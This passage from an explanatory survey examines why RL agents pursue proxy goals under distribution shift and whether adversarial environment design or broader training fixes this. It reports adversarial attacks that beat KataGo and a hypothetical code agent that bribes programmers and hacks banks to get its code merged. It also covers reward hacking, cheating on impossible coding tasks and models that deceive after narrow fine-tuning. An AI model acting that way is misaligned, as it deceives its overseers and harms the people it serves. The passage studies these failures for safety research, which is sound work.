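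$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, an agent can lose half the possible return in these configurations, which reduces its average return in training by only 0.0005. If they later make up 30% of the configurations it encounters, the same weakness reduces its average return by 0.15, or 300 times as much. Training that minimizes worst-case regret instead of average regret depends less on how often each configuration appears, but its guarantee also covers only the configurations on the list.

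### Drift from outside

Some drift is certain in physical systems. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) points out that motors and joints wear out and that deposits build up in pipes and vents, usually where no sensor records it. When a pump loses efficiency, the agent observes what looks like the same pump responding slightly differently to the same actions. This violates the premise that the agent can tell configurations apart. A common remedy is to give the agent a memory of recent observations, so that it can infer the pump's state from how the pump has been responding.

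Another remedy is to prepare for the worst case. Designers choose a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible dynamics, called the uncertainty set, and look for a policy that attains

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}} V_T(\pi),$$

where $V_T(\pi)$ is the return that the policy $\pi$ can expect under the dynamics $T$. Such a policy does as well as possible under whichever dynamics in the set are worst for it. If the set includes pumps that have lost up to 20% of their efficiency, it covers a pump that has lost 10%. It may not cover the different model that a technician installs three years later.

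A small change can make an agent perform worse. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The game ran on a second computer, which the agent watched through a camera and controlled through a device that imitated a keyboard. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human player scores 1, the agent reached 0.49 after 10 million training steps. Another agent, which also saw the game through a camera but whose game paused until it had chosen a move, reached 0.65.

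The researchers then moved the cropped area of the camera image up by 5 pixels, and both agents' scores dropped to about 0.02. The training images had varied through blur, reflections and flicker, but the crop had always been in the same place. Each score comes from a single trained agent, so the exact numbers might differ in another run, but the drop is far too large to be noise in the 100 test games.

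This is a failure of competence, not of goals. An agent that presses keys at random would score about as well, and neither agent showed any sign of skilfully pursuing something else. Training with slightly shifted crops might well have prevented the failure, but the researchers did not try it.

Alice's assistant fails for a different reason, because the pandemic does not affect its ability to book a table or set up a call. Drift exposes a proxy goal when it breaks the correlation between the proxy and the intended goal but leaves the agent's skills intact. Moving a camera mostly degrades the agent's skills, while a change in what people want, or in which actions serve them, is more likely to leave a competent agent doing the wrong thing.

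### Changes the agent brings about

An agent can also change its situation by doing its job well. In Shah and colleagues' monster gridworld, training and testing used the same rules and kinds of starting layout, and differed only in how long the agent played. The 14-by-14 grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Each apple earns a reward of 1. When a monster catches the agent, the agent loses 1 reward unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent cannot keep outrunning them. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

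The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in the shortest episodes. Later in an episode, trained agents have often destroyed every monster. The agents trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields they no longer needed and ended up with fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

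The agents from the shorter training fell somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. Training gave them some evidence against the proxy, since it rewarded them for eating apples and never for picking up a shield. But preferring shields was rarely a mistake within 25 steps.

More of the same training would probably not have helped. These agents had trained for at least 3 billion steps, or 120 million episodes of 25 steps. A generator could produce every possible starting layout and still not cover what comes later, because the agent has to destroy the monsters before it can experience a world without them. The designers solved this by letting episodes run until the consequences of the agent's success appeared. That was easy in a game where 100 steps were enough, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe real systems in which a single step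 takes from an hour to several months.

The problem should grow with an agent's abilities. Designers know how their system behaves in some set of environments, but in deployment it faces a larger set that includes the environments it creates. A route planner receives maps and returns routes, and new maps are much like the ones it trained on. But a program that runs a company could found subsidiaries, commission new software or lobby for different laws. Each of these could put it in situations that did not exist when its designers chose its training environments.

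Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that writes code, which human programmers approve by clicking a "merge" button, though they consider it implausible that events would happen exactly as written. As long as useful code is the best way to get approval, a program whose goal is to get people to click the button behaves just like one whose goal is to write useful code. The two goals lead to different behavior once the program can hack into banks and bribe the programmers, even if nothing else in the world has changed. Such failures could also spread if many powerful systems are in use, because one system's failure may alter conditions that were fixed during the training of the others.

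There is little evidence for this larger claim. The monster gridworld is a toy environment that its designers built to produce the failure, and the story about the merge button is a thought experiment. Limiting what a system can do would also limit the environments it can create. But the gridworld does show that an agent can leave its training distribution simply by succeeding.

### Opponents who look for the gap

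Other people can change an agent's situation deliberately, and the most thorough test of this comes from the board game Go, in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than most human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that beat it. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned to lure it into building a ring of stones around a smaller group. KataGo misjudges how vulnerable the ring is, and the attacker captures the ring.

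The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer began training the program on the attack in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its practice games started from positions based on the attack, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without searching ahead, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But the researchers could retrain the attacker too.

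Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this contest for several more rounds and tried two other defences. The table gives the attackers' win rates. "Visits" measure how much the program searches ahead before each move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits or more.

| Program | Training against attacks | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
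|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more ring positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more ring positions | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | positions from both December attacks added | new ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
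| KataGo variant | nine rounds of attack and defence | attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo variant | nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | none | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where it then could not recapture because of the rules against repeating the board. The attack did not use a ring.

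For the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the result. The final program lost a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But a separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of games against it. The new attack was another variation on the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but what the program learned from one did not reliably carry over to the next.

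KataGo's developer had suggested another explanation, that the weakness might come from KataGo's type of network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbouring areas. The transformer program tested this, since a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore such positions.

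Retraining made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The one that won 65% against the December 2023 version won 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Still, Tseng and colleagues conclude in the April 2025 version of their paper that none of the defences withstood attackers that could adapt.

More recent evidence from a card game also suggests that ordinary matches are a poor way to detect this kind of weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to beat them. The comparison used one training run per defending agent.

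These results are only indirect evidence about goals. KataGo received the right reward for winning, and it apparently still played to win when it lost its rings, but it misjudged the position. The attack does show that an opponent can change the frequencies in the calculation above. Ring positions are presumably so rare in self-play that misjudging them barely reduced KataGo's reward, whereas an attacker can try to produce one in every game, which moves $\beta$ from nearly 0 towards 1.

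Rarity also doesn't protect an agent with a proxy goal if someone can gain by causing the rare situation. An opponent could easily have exploited the agent that followed its partner to the coloured spheres by leading it through them in the wrong order. People can have a similar effect without being hostile. If drivers learn that a driverless car always gives way, more of them may cut in front of it, making a situation that was rare in the training data common.

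Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy place to build a robust program. Opponents have a limited number of legal moves, and the program's average play is already much better than a human's. Their findings are therefore evidence against expecting a few rounds of retraining to be enough elsewhere. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power compared with finding it. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore eventually work.

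### Can the agent simply keep learning?

If the world keeps changing, designers could let training continue in deployment, so that the agent learns from each new situation. Go suits this approach because a program that loses can play another game, and the result is known as soon as each game ends. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence of this kind, in which the program updates itself while opponents are still trying to learn to beat it.

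Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, the tree-chopping environment described earlier, shows what can go wrong elsewhere. Its agent never stops learning, and nobody resets its environment. It earns 1 for every tree it chops down on a grid that holds up to ten. When $n$ trees are standing and there is room for another, the probability that a new one grows is

$$r(n) = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

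With seven trees left, the probability that a new tree appears is about 0.26 per step. With one tree left, it is still about 0.09, so a new tree takes between 11 and 12 steps on average. With none left, the probability is one in a million per step.

The agent's reward reached an early peak and then collapsed. Once the agent was skilled enough, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to cut fewer. The reward function was correct throughout, but chopping the last tree earned as much immediate reward as chopping any other, and the agent lost reward only later, because trees that would have grown did not.

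The agent also had more chances to recover than many real systems would have. It was learning from 256 copies of the grid at once, so even if all of them had been bare, a new tree would have appeared somewhere about every 3,900 steps, compared with an average of a million steps for a single bare grid. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent still destroyed the forest and never recovered, because even if it continued training, there was no further reward to learn from without trees.

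Continual learning therefore works only if mistakes are reversible and feedback arrives before the damage is too great. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that many real systems exist in only one copy, that the agent has to behave acceptably while it learns, and that rewards may take months to arrive. Even a harmless task can be slow to relearn. Zhou and colleagues' Breakout agent made most of its progress in its first million steps, which took about two days at the speed of the real equipment. An agent with a higher-stakes task may not have that much time to relearn.

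The feedback must also remain reliable. In the story about Alice, the assistant tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and she believes it and agrees to go to the restaurant. If the assistant treats her agreement as approval, further training will reinforce the wrong goal. The longer an agent influences the people who judge it, the less their approval may reflect what they would have wanted without that influence.

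Learning from new situations can also weaken what the agent learned from old ones. The Go programs in the nine-round defence continued to beat earlier attackers, and Tseng and colleagues attribute this to training data that still included games from every round. An agent that trains only on its latest experience lacks that protection when an old situation returns.

Designers can act in advance to make some mistakes reversible. In the Tree Gridworld, a rule against chopping when only three trees remain would keep the chance of a new tree at about 0.17 per step, so the forest would soon start to recover. But the designers would have to know before deployment that the trees can run out.

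## Can training seek out the situations that separate the goals?

The remedies so far depend on someone knowing what to vary, such as the position of the coin or the length of an episode. Alternatively, a program can search for the configurations where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve, and train the agent on those. If a mouse ignores the cheese, the search should find mazes where it loses the most reward by doing so, even if nobody has identified the corner as a proxy. This approach, called unsupervised environment design, goes back to *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Researchers first promoted it as a way to speed up training and make agents more capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later asked whether it also prevents goal misgeneralization.

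### Training against the worst configuration

Researchers call the program that picks the configurations the adversary. It looks for a distribution $\Lambda$ that maximizes the agent's regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the return the agent gets. The agent looks for a policy that keeps this maximum as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\Lambda}\; G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda).$$

This objective is called minimax expected regret. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the adversary can't do better than picking the agent's worst configuration every time.

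Suppose the cheese can be in three places, and a mouse can earn a reward of 1 in every maze. Ordinary training puts the cheese in the corner 98% of the time. The table shows the regret of three mice.

| Mouse | Cheese in the corner (98%) | Cheese in the centre (1%) | Cheese in the opposite corner (1%) | Average regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs to the corner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
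| Ignores cheese in the opposite corner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Always gets the cheese, but slowly | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training on average return favours the second mouse and ranks the third last. Minimax expected regret favours the third mouse, which never loses more than 0.05.

If the adversary can respond to the first mouse, it moves the cheese to the centre or the opposite corner, where the mouse earns nothing. If the mouse learns to go to the centre, its regret there falls to 0, so the adversary puts the cheese in the opposite corner every time. A mouse that ignores the cheese there now loses its entire reward, instead of 1% of it.

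An adversary that simply minimized the agent's return would not have this effect, because it could wall off the cheese. No mouse can earn anything in such a maze, so the return is as low as possible, but the regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this kind of adversary in Cheese in the Corner. In most settings, about 80% of the mazes it selected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary generator. The agents then did badly even in ordinary mazes.

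### Why the guarantee covers every shift inside the space

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns any policy $\pi$ whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. For every deployment distribution over the same configurations, it states that

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon.$$

An agent that can see which configuration it is in could act optimally in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and $\pi$ has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so regret there is also at most $\varepsilon$. The inequality follows because regret is the shortfall from the best possible return.

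This argument does not depend on the proxy goal or the share of distinguishing configurations. The theorem therefore covers proxies that nobody has thought of, and it still holds if a configuration makes up one in a billion training cases but every deployment case. Conversely, a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every distribution satisfies the minimax condition to within $\varepsilon$. If the adversary finds only distributions within $\eta$ of the worst, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

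The guarantee is this strong because it requires regret below 0.05 in every maze, which is much harder to achieve than average regret below 0.05. The theorem doesn't show that any training method meets this requirement.

### Keeping a list of difficult mazes

Practical methods can't search every configuration, so they keep a list of those in which the agent seems to have the most to gain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), keeps a list, or buffer, of 4,096 mazes.

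In about two-thirds of the cycles, PLR draws 256 new mazes from the ordinary generator. The agent plays them but does not learn from them. PLR estimates the agent's regret in each maze and puts the mazes with the highest estimates in the buffer, where they replace mazes with lower estimates.

In the remaining cycles, PLR draws mazes from the buffer, trains the agent on them and updates their regret estimates. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the rule for drawing them, which combines two probabilities. One is higher for mazes with high estimated regret, and the other is higher for mazes whose estimates are old, since the agent may have changed since then. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the first a weight of 90% and the second 10%.

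The word "robust" refers to the rule that the agent learns only from the buffer. An earlier version also trained the agent on newly drawn mazes and had no guarantee. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) showed how to modify that version so that the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible if the agent and adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

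PLR can only repeat mazes that the generator has already produced. The second method, ACCEL, adds an editing step after each training cycle. It makes 12 small random changes to each maze the agent has just trained on, then estimates the agent's regret in the edited maze. If the regret is high, ACCEL adds the edited maze to the buffer and may edit it again later.

In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting place, but it could not move the cheese. So ACCEL could not turn an ordinary maze into one that separates the goals. But once the generator had produced a maze with the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could fill the buffer with variations on it.

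### Estimating regret

Both methods require the agent's average return in a maze and the highest return possible there. The first is easy to estimate from recent runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two estimators for the second.

The oracle solves the maze with a graph algorithm. If the shortest path to the cheese takes 20 steps and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999, the best return is $0.999^{19}$, or about 0.98. In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 orders in which to collect keys and open chests. This is feasible in a small grid, but nobody could compute the best drive through a city this way.

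The other estimator, called max-latest, subtracts the agent's average return from the highest return it has ever achieved in that maze. This works in any environment, but it can miss the mazes that matter most. Suppose the mouse has always run to the corner in a maze with the cheese elsewhere. Its highest and average returns are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 0.98. The mouse has to reach the cheese at least once, perhaps through a random move, before the estimate can rise above 0.

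### Results in the three mazes

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the generator's mazes were distinguishing, whereas domain randomization needed about 10%. Some of the methods still did so at even lower percentages. The improvement came from the buffers, which in nearly every experiment contained a much larger proportion of distinguishing mazes than the generator produced.

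The best combination, ACCEL with the oracle, was robust in all three environments at every positive share the researchers tried, down to 0.00001. A version of ACCEL whose edits usually put the cheese back in the corner did worse, which suggests that much of ACCEL's advantage came from copying the few distinguishing mazes it found.

The regret-based methods were also less sensitive to how the agent saw the maze. Adding grids for the dish in Cheese on a Dish had made domain randomization fail more often, but it hardly affected the regret-based methods. This is encouraging because designers seldom know an agent's inductive bias. However, some agents trained with these methods still ignored cheese in particular places. The methods also took about twice as long to run, 80 minutes instead of 40, because the agent had to play many mazes to measure its regret.

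When the generator produced no distinguishing mazes, only one version of ACCEL succeeded. That version's last edit placed the cheese at random, or in Keys and Chests changed the numbers of keys and chests, so it could create distinguishing mazes from ordinary ones. Someone had to write an edit that moved the cheese, but didn't have to tell the program that the corner was the proxy or how often to move the cheese.

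In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomization. An agent seldom gets a high return by luck in a maze with only three chests, so its best return there is a poor guide to what it could have achieved. Suppose it could earn 2.9 in such a maze but has never earned more than 1, and now averages 0.9. The estimated regret is 0.1, while the true regret is 2. In an ordinary maze with ten chests, it may have earned 2.9 once and now average 2.5, for an estimated regret of 0.4. The program then ranks the ordinary maze higher, and ACCEL makes matters worse by filling the buffer with copies of it. The same method worked well with the oracle, so the problem was the estimate, not the idea of training on high regret.

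### The configuration has to be within reach

An adversary can choose only configurations it can build. If the cheese is in the corner in all of them, a corner-seeking mouse has no regret in any of them, and even a perfect adversary cannot find one that separates seeking the corner from seeking the cheese. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. Suppose a proxy goal has the same optimal policies as the intended goal in every training environment. A method that may return any competent agent that behaves optimally in those environments may then return one that pursues the proxy, however badly that agent does once the goals diverge.

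Designers still have to decide what an adversary can vary in the environment. A search over wall layouts, for example, will never reveal that CoinRun agents run through the end wall when it is permeable, because every wall in those layouts is solid. But designers no longer have to guess which of the allowed variations matter or combine them in the right proportions.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that this will improve as systems become more capable. A program that is better at solving problems should also be better at inventing situations that expose an agent's weaknesses, so the adversary could keep pace with the agent. This is an argument rather than a finding. It also applies only to situations the adversary can create in a simulator or world model, so even a capable adversary can't make up for something important that the simulator leaves out.

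### The reward has to be right in strange places

Theorem 2 guarantees a high return on the reward function the designers wrote, so the guarantee's value depends on how accurate that function is. Ordinary training tolerates rare mistakes in the reward fairly well. If the reward is wrong in one maze in a million, the agent hardly ever trains in that maze, and following the wrong reward there would add almost nothing to its average return.

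The better an adversary is at finding rare configurations, the better it also is at finding the designers' mistakes. Suppose a bug rewards the mouse for sitting beside the cheese instead of eating it, but only when a wall is in a certain place. A mouse that eats the cheese there has high regret under the faulty reward, so the adversary will keep producing that maze until the mouse stops eating cheese in it.

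A person can check what the adversary finds in a maze with a simple reward rule, but the right reward may be unclear in other environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare configurations and still encourage safe behaviour there.

### When the worst case has nothing left to teach

The proof of Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent can see which configuration it is in. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows how unavoidable regret can halt learning.

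In one thought experiment, a T-shaped maze has a goal at the end of one arm, but the agent can't see which. It earns 1 for choosing the right arm and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing at random earns 0 on average, while an agent that knew the answer would earn 1, so the regret, which is the gap between the two, is 1. The agent can't do better than this in the worst case. In ordinary mazes, the agent earns at most 0.9, and nothing if it fails, so its regret never exceeds 0.9 even if it has learned nothing about them. An adversary that always chooses the mazes with the highest regret therefore shows the agent only T-mazes, where it has nothing left to learn, even though it could still improve in the ordinary ones.

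A version of Theorem 2 for agents with limited information adds this gap to the tolerance. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes in which all regret is avoidable, the gap is 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the agent's return is within $1+\varepsilon$ of the best return, which guarantees nothing when the best return is 0.9.

Beukman and colleagues confirmed the effect in a game with 64 levers, one of which was correct. In some configurations, the agent could see which lever was correct. In others, it had to guess, and the rewards and penalties were ten times as large. Even with exact regret, PLR trained almost entirely on the guessing version. The agent did as well as possible there, with a success rate of about 1 in 64, but it failed when it could see the correct lever.

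Their remedy, ReMiDi, runs the adversary in rounds. Once the agent has done as well as it can in the worst configurations, the method fixes its behaviour in every situation that could arise in them. The adversary then looks for high regret in the remaining configurations, and the process repeats. In the lever game, this produced an agent that picked the correct lever every time it could see the answer, and guessed no worse than before when it couldn't. The method assumes that designers can work out whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier round's configurations, which may be impractical in larger environments.

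Beukman and colleagues built their tests to show the problem, and acknowledge that it had caused little trouble in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that inaccurate regret estimates keep the adversary from settling on cases where regret is unavoidable. More accurate estimates would help in Keys and Chests, but they would also make training more likely to stall this way wherever an agent must act on incomplete information.

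### Better estimates and bigger mazes

Estimating regret is still difficult. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimation "a fundamental challenge" and says that a method may waste training on tasks where the agent does badly by chance, or overlook tasks the agent could learn from.

One alternative is to train a second agent and use its return as the standard, as the first method of this kind did. Another is to train a policy from scratch for each configuration, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this requires a lot of computation when each policy is slow to learn.

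Other methods replace regret with a score called learnability, which favors tasks that the agent sometimes solves. If $p$ is the agent's success rate on a task, its learnability is $p(1-p)$. This is highest, at 0.25, when the agent solves the task half the time, and zero when it always or never solves it. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score, partly because the usual regret estimates correlate poorly with learnability. If a mouse with the wrong goal reached the cheese by accident in 5% of its attempts at a maze, that maze would score 0.0475, compared with 0.0099 for a maze it solves 99% of the time. A maze in which it never reaches the cheese would score zero, although its regret there is greatest.

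Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, look for missed opportunities within a run. Let $V(s_t)$ be the return that the agent's current policy can expect from the state it reaches at step $t$, and $r_k$ the reward at step $k$. In an environment without chance events,

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) \;\geq\; \max_{t}\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{k}r_k + \gamma^{t}V(s_t)\right) - V(s_0).$$

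The agent could have repeated its moves up to step $t$ and then carried on as usual, so the best policy must do at least that well. Suppose a mouse's expected return is 0.3 at the start and rises to 0.8 when it happens to pick up a key. Ignoring any discount for delay, its regret is at least 0.5, even if it gets no reward in this run.

Their estimate, maximised negative advantage, averages a version of this gap over the whole run. It relies on the critic's estimates of $V$, so unsolvable mazes could score highly if the critic is optimistic. To prevent this, the method gives a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved, so it too misses a maze in which the mouse has never reached the cheese.

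Mead and colleagues tested the new regret estimate in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random layouts, the agent can ignore both and walk to the goal, but in a few, the door blocks the only path. On test mazes that required the key, PLR did extremely poorly with the two usual regret estimates, and learnability also did poorly. With the new estimate, PLR did better than every earlier method in the comparison.

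PLR and ACCEL fell behind, however, when the researchers enlarged the training mazes from 13 by 13 to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. Larger random mazes rarely require the key. PLR draws every maze in its buffer at random, and ACCEL's edits help only if small random changes lead towards mazes that require the key.

Mead and colleagues use a generator, DEGen, that learns which mazes to build. Earlier generators of this kind completed the maze before the agent entered it and received a single score at the end, which made it hard to tell which of the many walls had made the maze difficult. DEGen builds only what the agent is about to see and receives feedback as the agent moves. It did best in the key mazes at every size, and its advantage grew with maze size, but training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL. It also requires knowing which parts of the environment the agent can see, which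 is simple in a grid and much harder for a robot. The researchers suggest that a world model guided by a regret estimate could generate the agent's observations directly.

These experiments measured whether agents could solve mazes, not which of two goals they pursued, so it is uncertain how far the improvements carry over to the choice of goal. A method that finds the rare mazes where a key matters might also find mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. The comparison is imperfect because a mouse may reach the corner skillfully and have a critic that expects a reward there.

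Earlier guarantees for this kind of training applied only if the agent and the adversary settled into an equilibrium, which they may never do. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that provably converges when one side's gain is the other's loss. The algorithm outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments. But because the problem isn't convex in the agent's parameters, convergence does not ensure that the agent has found the best minimax policy.

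### Giving the agent extra abilities

A proposal from 2022 leaves more of the search to the agent. Occasionally during training, the agent would gain "superpowers", such as the ability to walk through walls, teleport or move the coin. It would also have an incentive to explore states where it is unsure of the reward. An agent trained on yellow coins might create a yellow line, find that the line earns no reward, and then try a red coin. The proposal included a plan for experiments but no results.

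Its main advantage is that it accounts for what a more skilled agent could do. In the monster gridworld, an agent that could remove every monster at once would discover within a few steps that shields had become useless, even if its training episodes were short.

Critics replied that giving the agent these powers is just another way of randomizing environments, though it might be more efficient. Designers have to program each power into a simulator, so they could instead apply its effects at random, for example by starting some episodes without monsters or putting the coin in a random place.

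The proposal's supporters largely accepted this for agents that learn only from experience, though they expected their approach to scale better because the agent would find its own difficult cases. They saw a bigger difference for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Such an agent could rewrite the model's state and be rewarded according to whether its designers wanted the world it imagined. It could then practise with far more power than any simulator offers, so the later step to real power would be smaller. The critics asked how anyone would train an agent to rewrite the model it uses to choose its actions, or find the part of the model that corresponds to moving the coin.

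For the toy environments in this debate, the critics seem to be right. If designers know enough to program a power that moves the coin, they know enough to move it themselves. An agent that ignores the coin also gains nothing from using that power, so whether it does depends on its incentive to explore. A regret-maximizing adversary would be rewarded for moving the coin as soon as doing so exposed a loss. The proposal is more useful when designers can program an ability but can't foresee its consequences, as with an agent that could write and run its own software.

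Giving an agent powers also creates problems. An agent that can always teleport to the coin may never learn to jump over obstacles, so it would have to do most of its training without powers. But training with powers only some of the time could teach it to pursue the coin when it has them and run to the end of the level when it doesn't. Supporters thought this unlikely because a single rule for both cases would be simpler to learn, which again assumes that the agent's inductive bias favors the simpler rule.

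## Does broader training fix the goals of language-model agents?

Existing agents that write and run their own software are built around a language model, a network that first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then train the model by reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet. The model receives each task as a written prompt and works through tools such as a command line or a browser. A grader, which may be an automatic test or another model with a list of criteria, turns the result into a reward.

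OpenAI describes one such set-up in an August 2026 technical report. Each task ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer on which the agent could run commands, browse and install software. The settings varied by task, so some runs had no internet access and others had a little. A configuration for this kind of agent therefore includes the prompt's wording, files, tools, permissions, network connections, the time allowed, and any people or other agents it can reach.

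Designers don't deliberately choose every situation an agent meets in training. In May 2026, an OpenAI training task required an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but the sandbox blocked internet access, which made the task impossible. OpenAI had not intended this, so presumably nobody had decided what the agent should do.

### Why language models might need less coverage

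A CoinRun agent starts with random weights and learns about coins only through training on the game. Before a language model receives any reward, it is pretrained to predict text that includes many descriptions of coins, cheating, permission and harm. Designers can also state the intended goal in the prompt, for instance "repair the program without changing the tests", so the agent doesn't have to infer it from rewards alone. If pretraining gives the model an inductive bias towards goals that people would recognize, far fewer environments might be enough to settle what it pursues.

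The text a model is trained on affects how it generalizes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, which sets out how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them for good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if their documents described different specs. The method also substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agents. This supports the optimists, since written descriptions influenced the models' values, but it also means that the fine-tuning alone did not determine those values.

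Training text may also have unwanted effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the hypothesis that models trained on many accounts of AI systems turning against people will behave that way themselves.

### Good behaviour that spreads beyond its examples

Narrow training can have wide effects. For example, models that learn to write insecure code can also begin to deceive people and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* whether good behaviour spreads in the same way.

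They generated conversations to train fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve domains such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user has 50 minutes to make the lights on 620 warehouse robots look brighter for a visitor, and a good answer proposes the least risky way to do it. For one model, 5% of the reinforcement learning used these conversations and the rest used OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks. A comparison model was trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computing power.

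The researchers then tested both models on 53 evaluations that other people had developed or OpenAI had built separately. The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of them, and the average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3.

Two more runs tested whether the gains came only from training conversations that resembled the evaluations. A model whose 5% contained nothing about health or science still improved on health evaluations. Another, whose 5% was entirely about health, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score on impossible coding tasks, which encourage cheating, rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better. The CoinRun agents that learned to pursue the coin had seen some displaced coins in training, whereas this model got better at avoiding cheating in coding, a different field from the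 health conversations in its 5%.

A further run kept the same conversations, but the grader rewarded general helpfulness instead of the fifteen traits. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas it had improved on seven with the original rewards. So a wider range of situations had no measurable benefit unless the rewards favoured the intended behaviour in them.

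The improvement also persisted after some attempts to undo it. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's score fell by 0.36. However, this comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so the extra conversations may not explain the difference.

The training probably did not produce a single, general goal of behaving well. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, a model's rank on one alignment evaluation poorly predicted its rank on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that this is higher than chance would produce and consider it evidence of some shared tendency. But because the correlation is so weak, good results on a few dozen evaluations give little assurance that a model will behave well in a situation none of them covers.

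### From conversation to action

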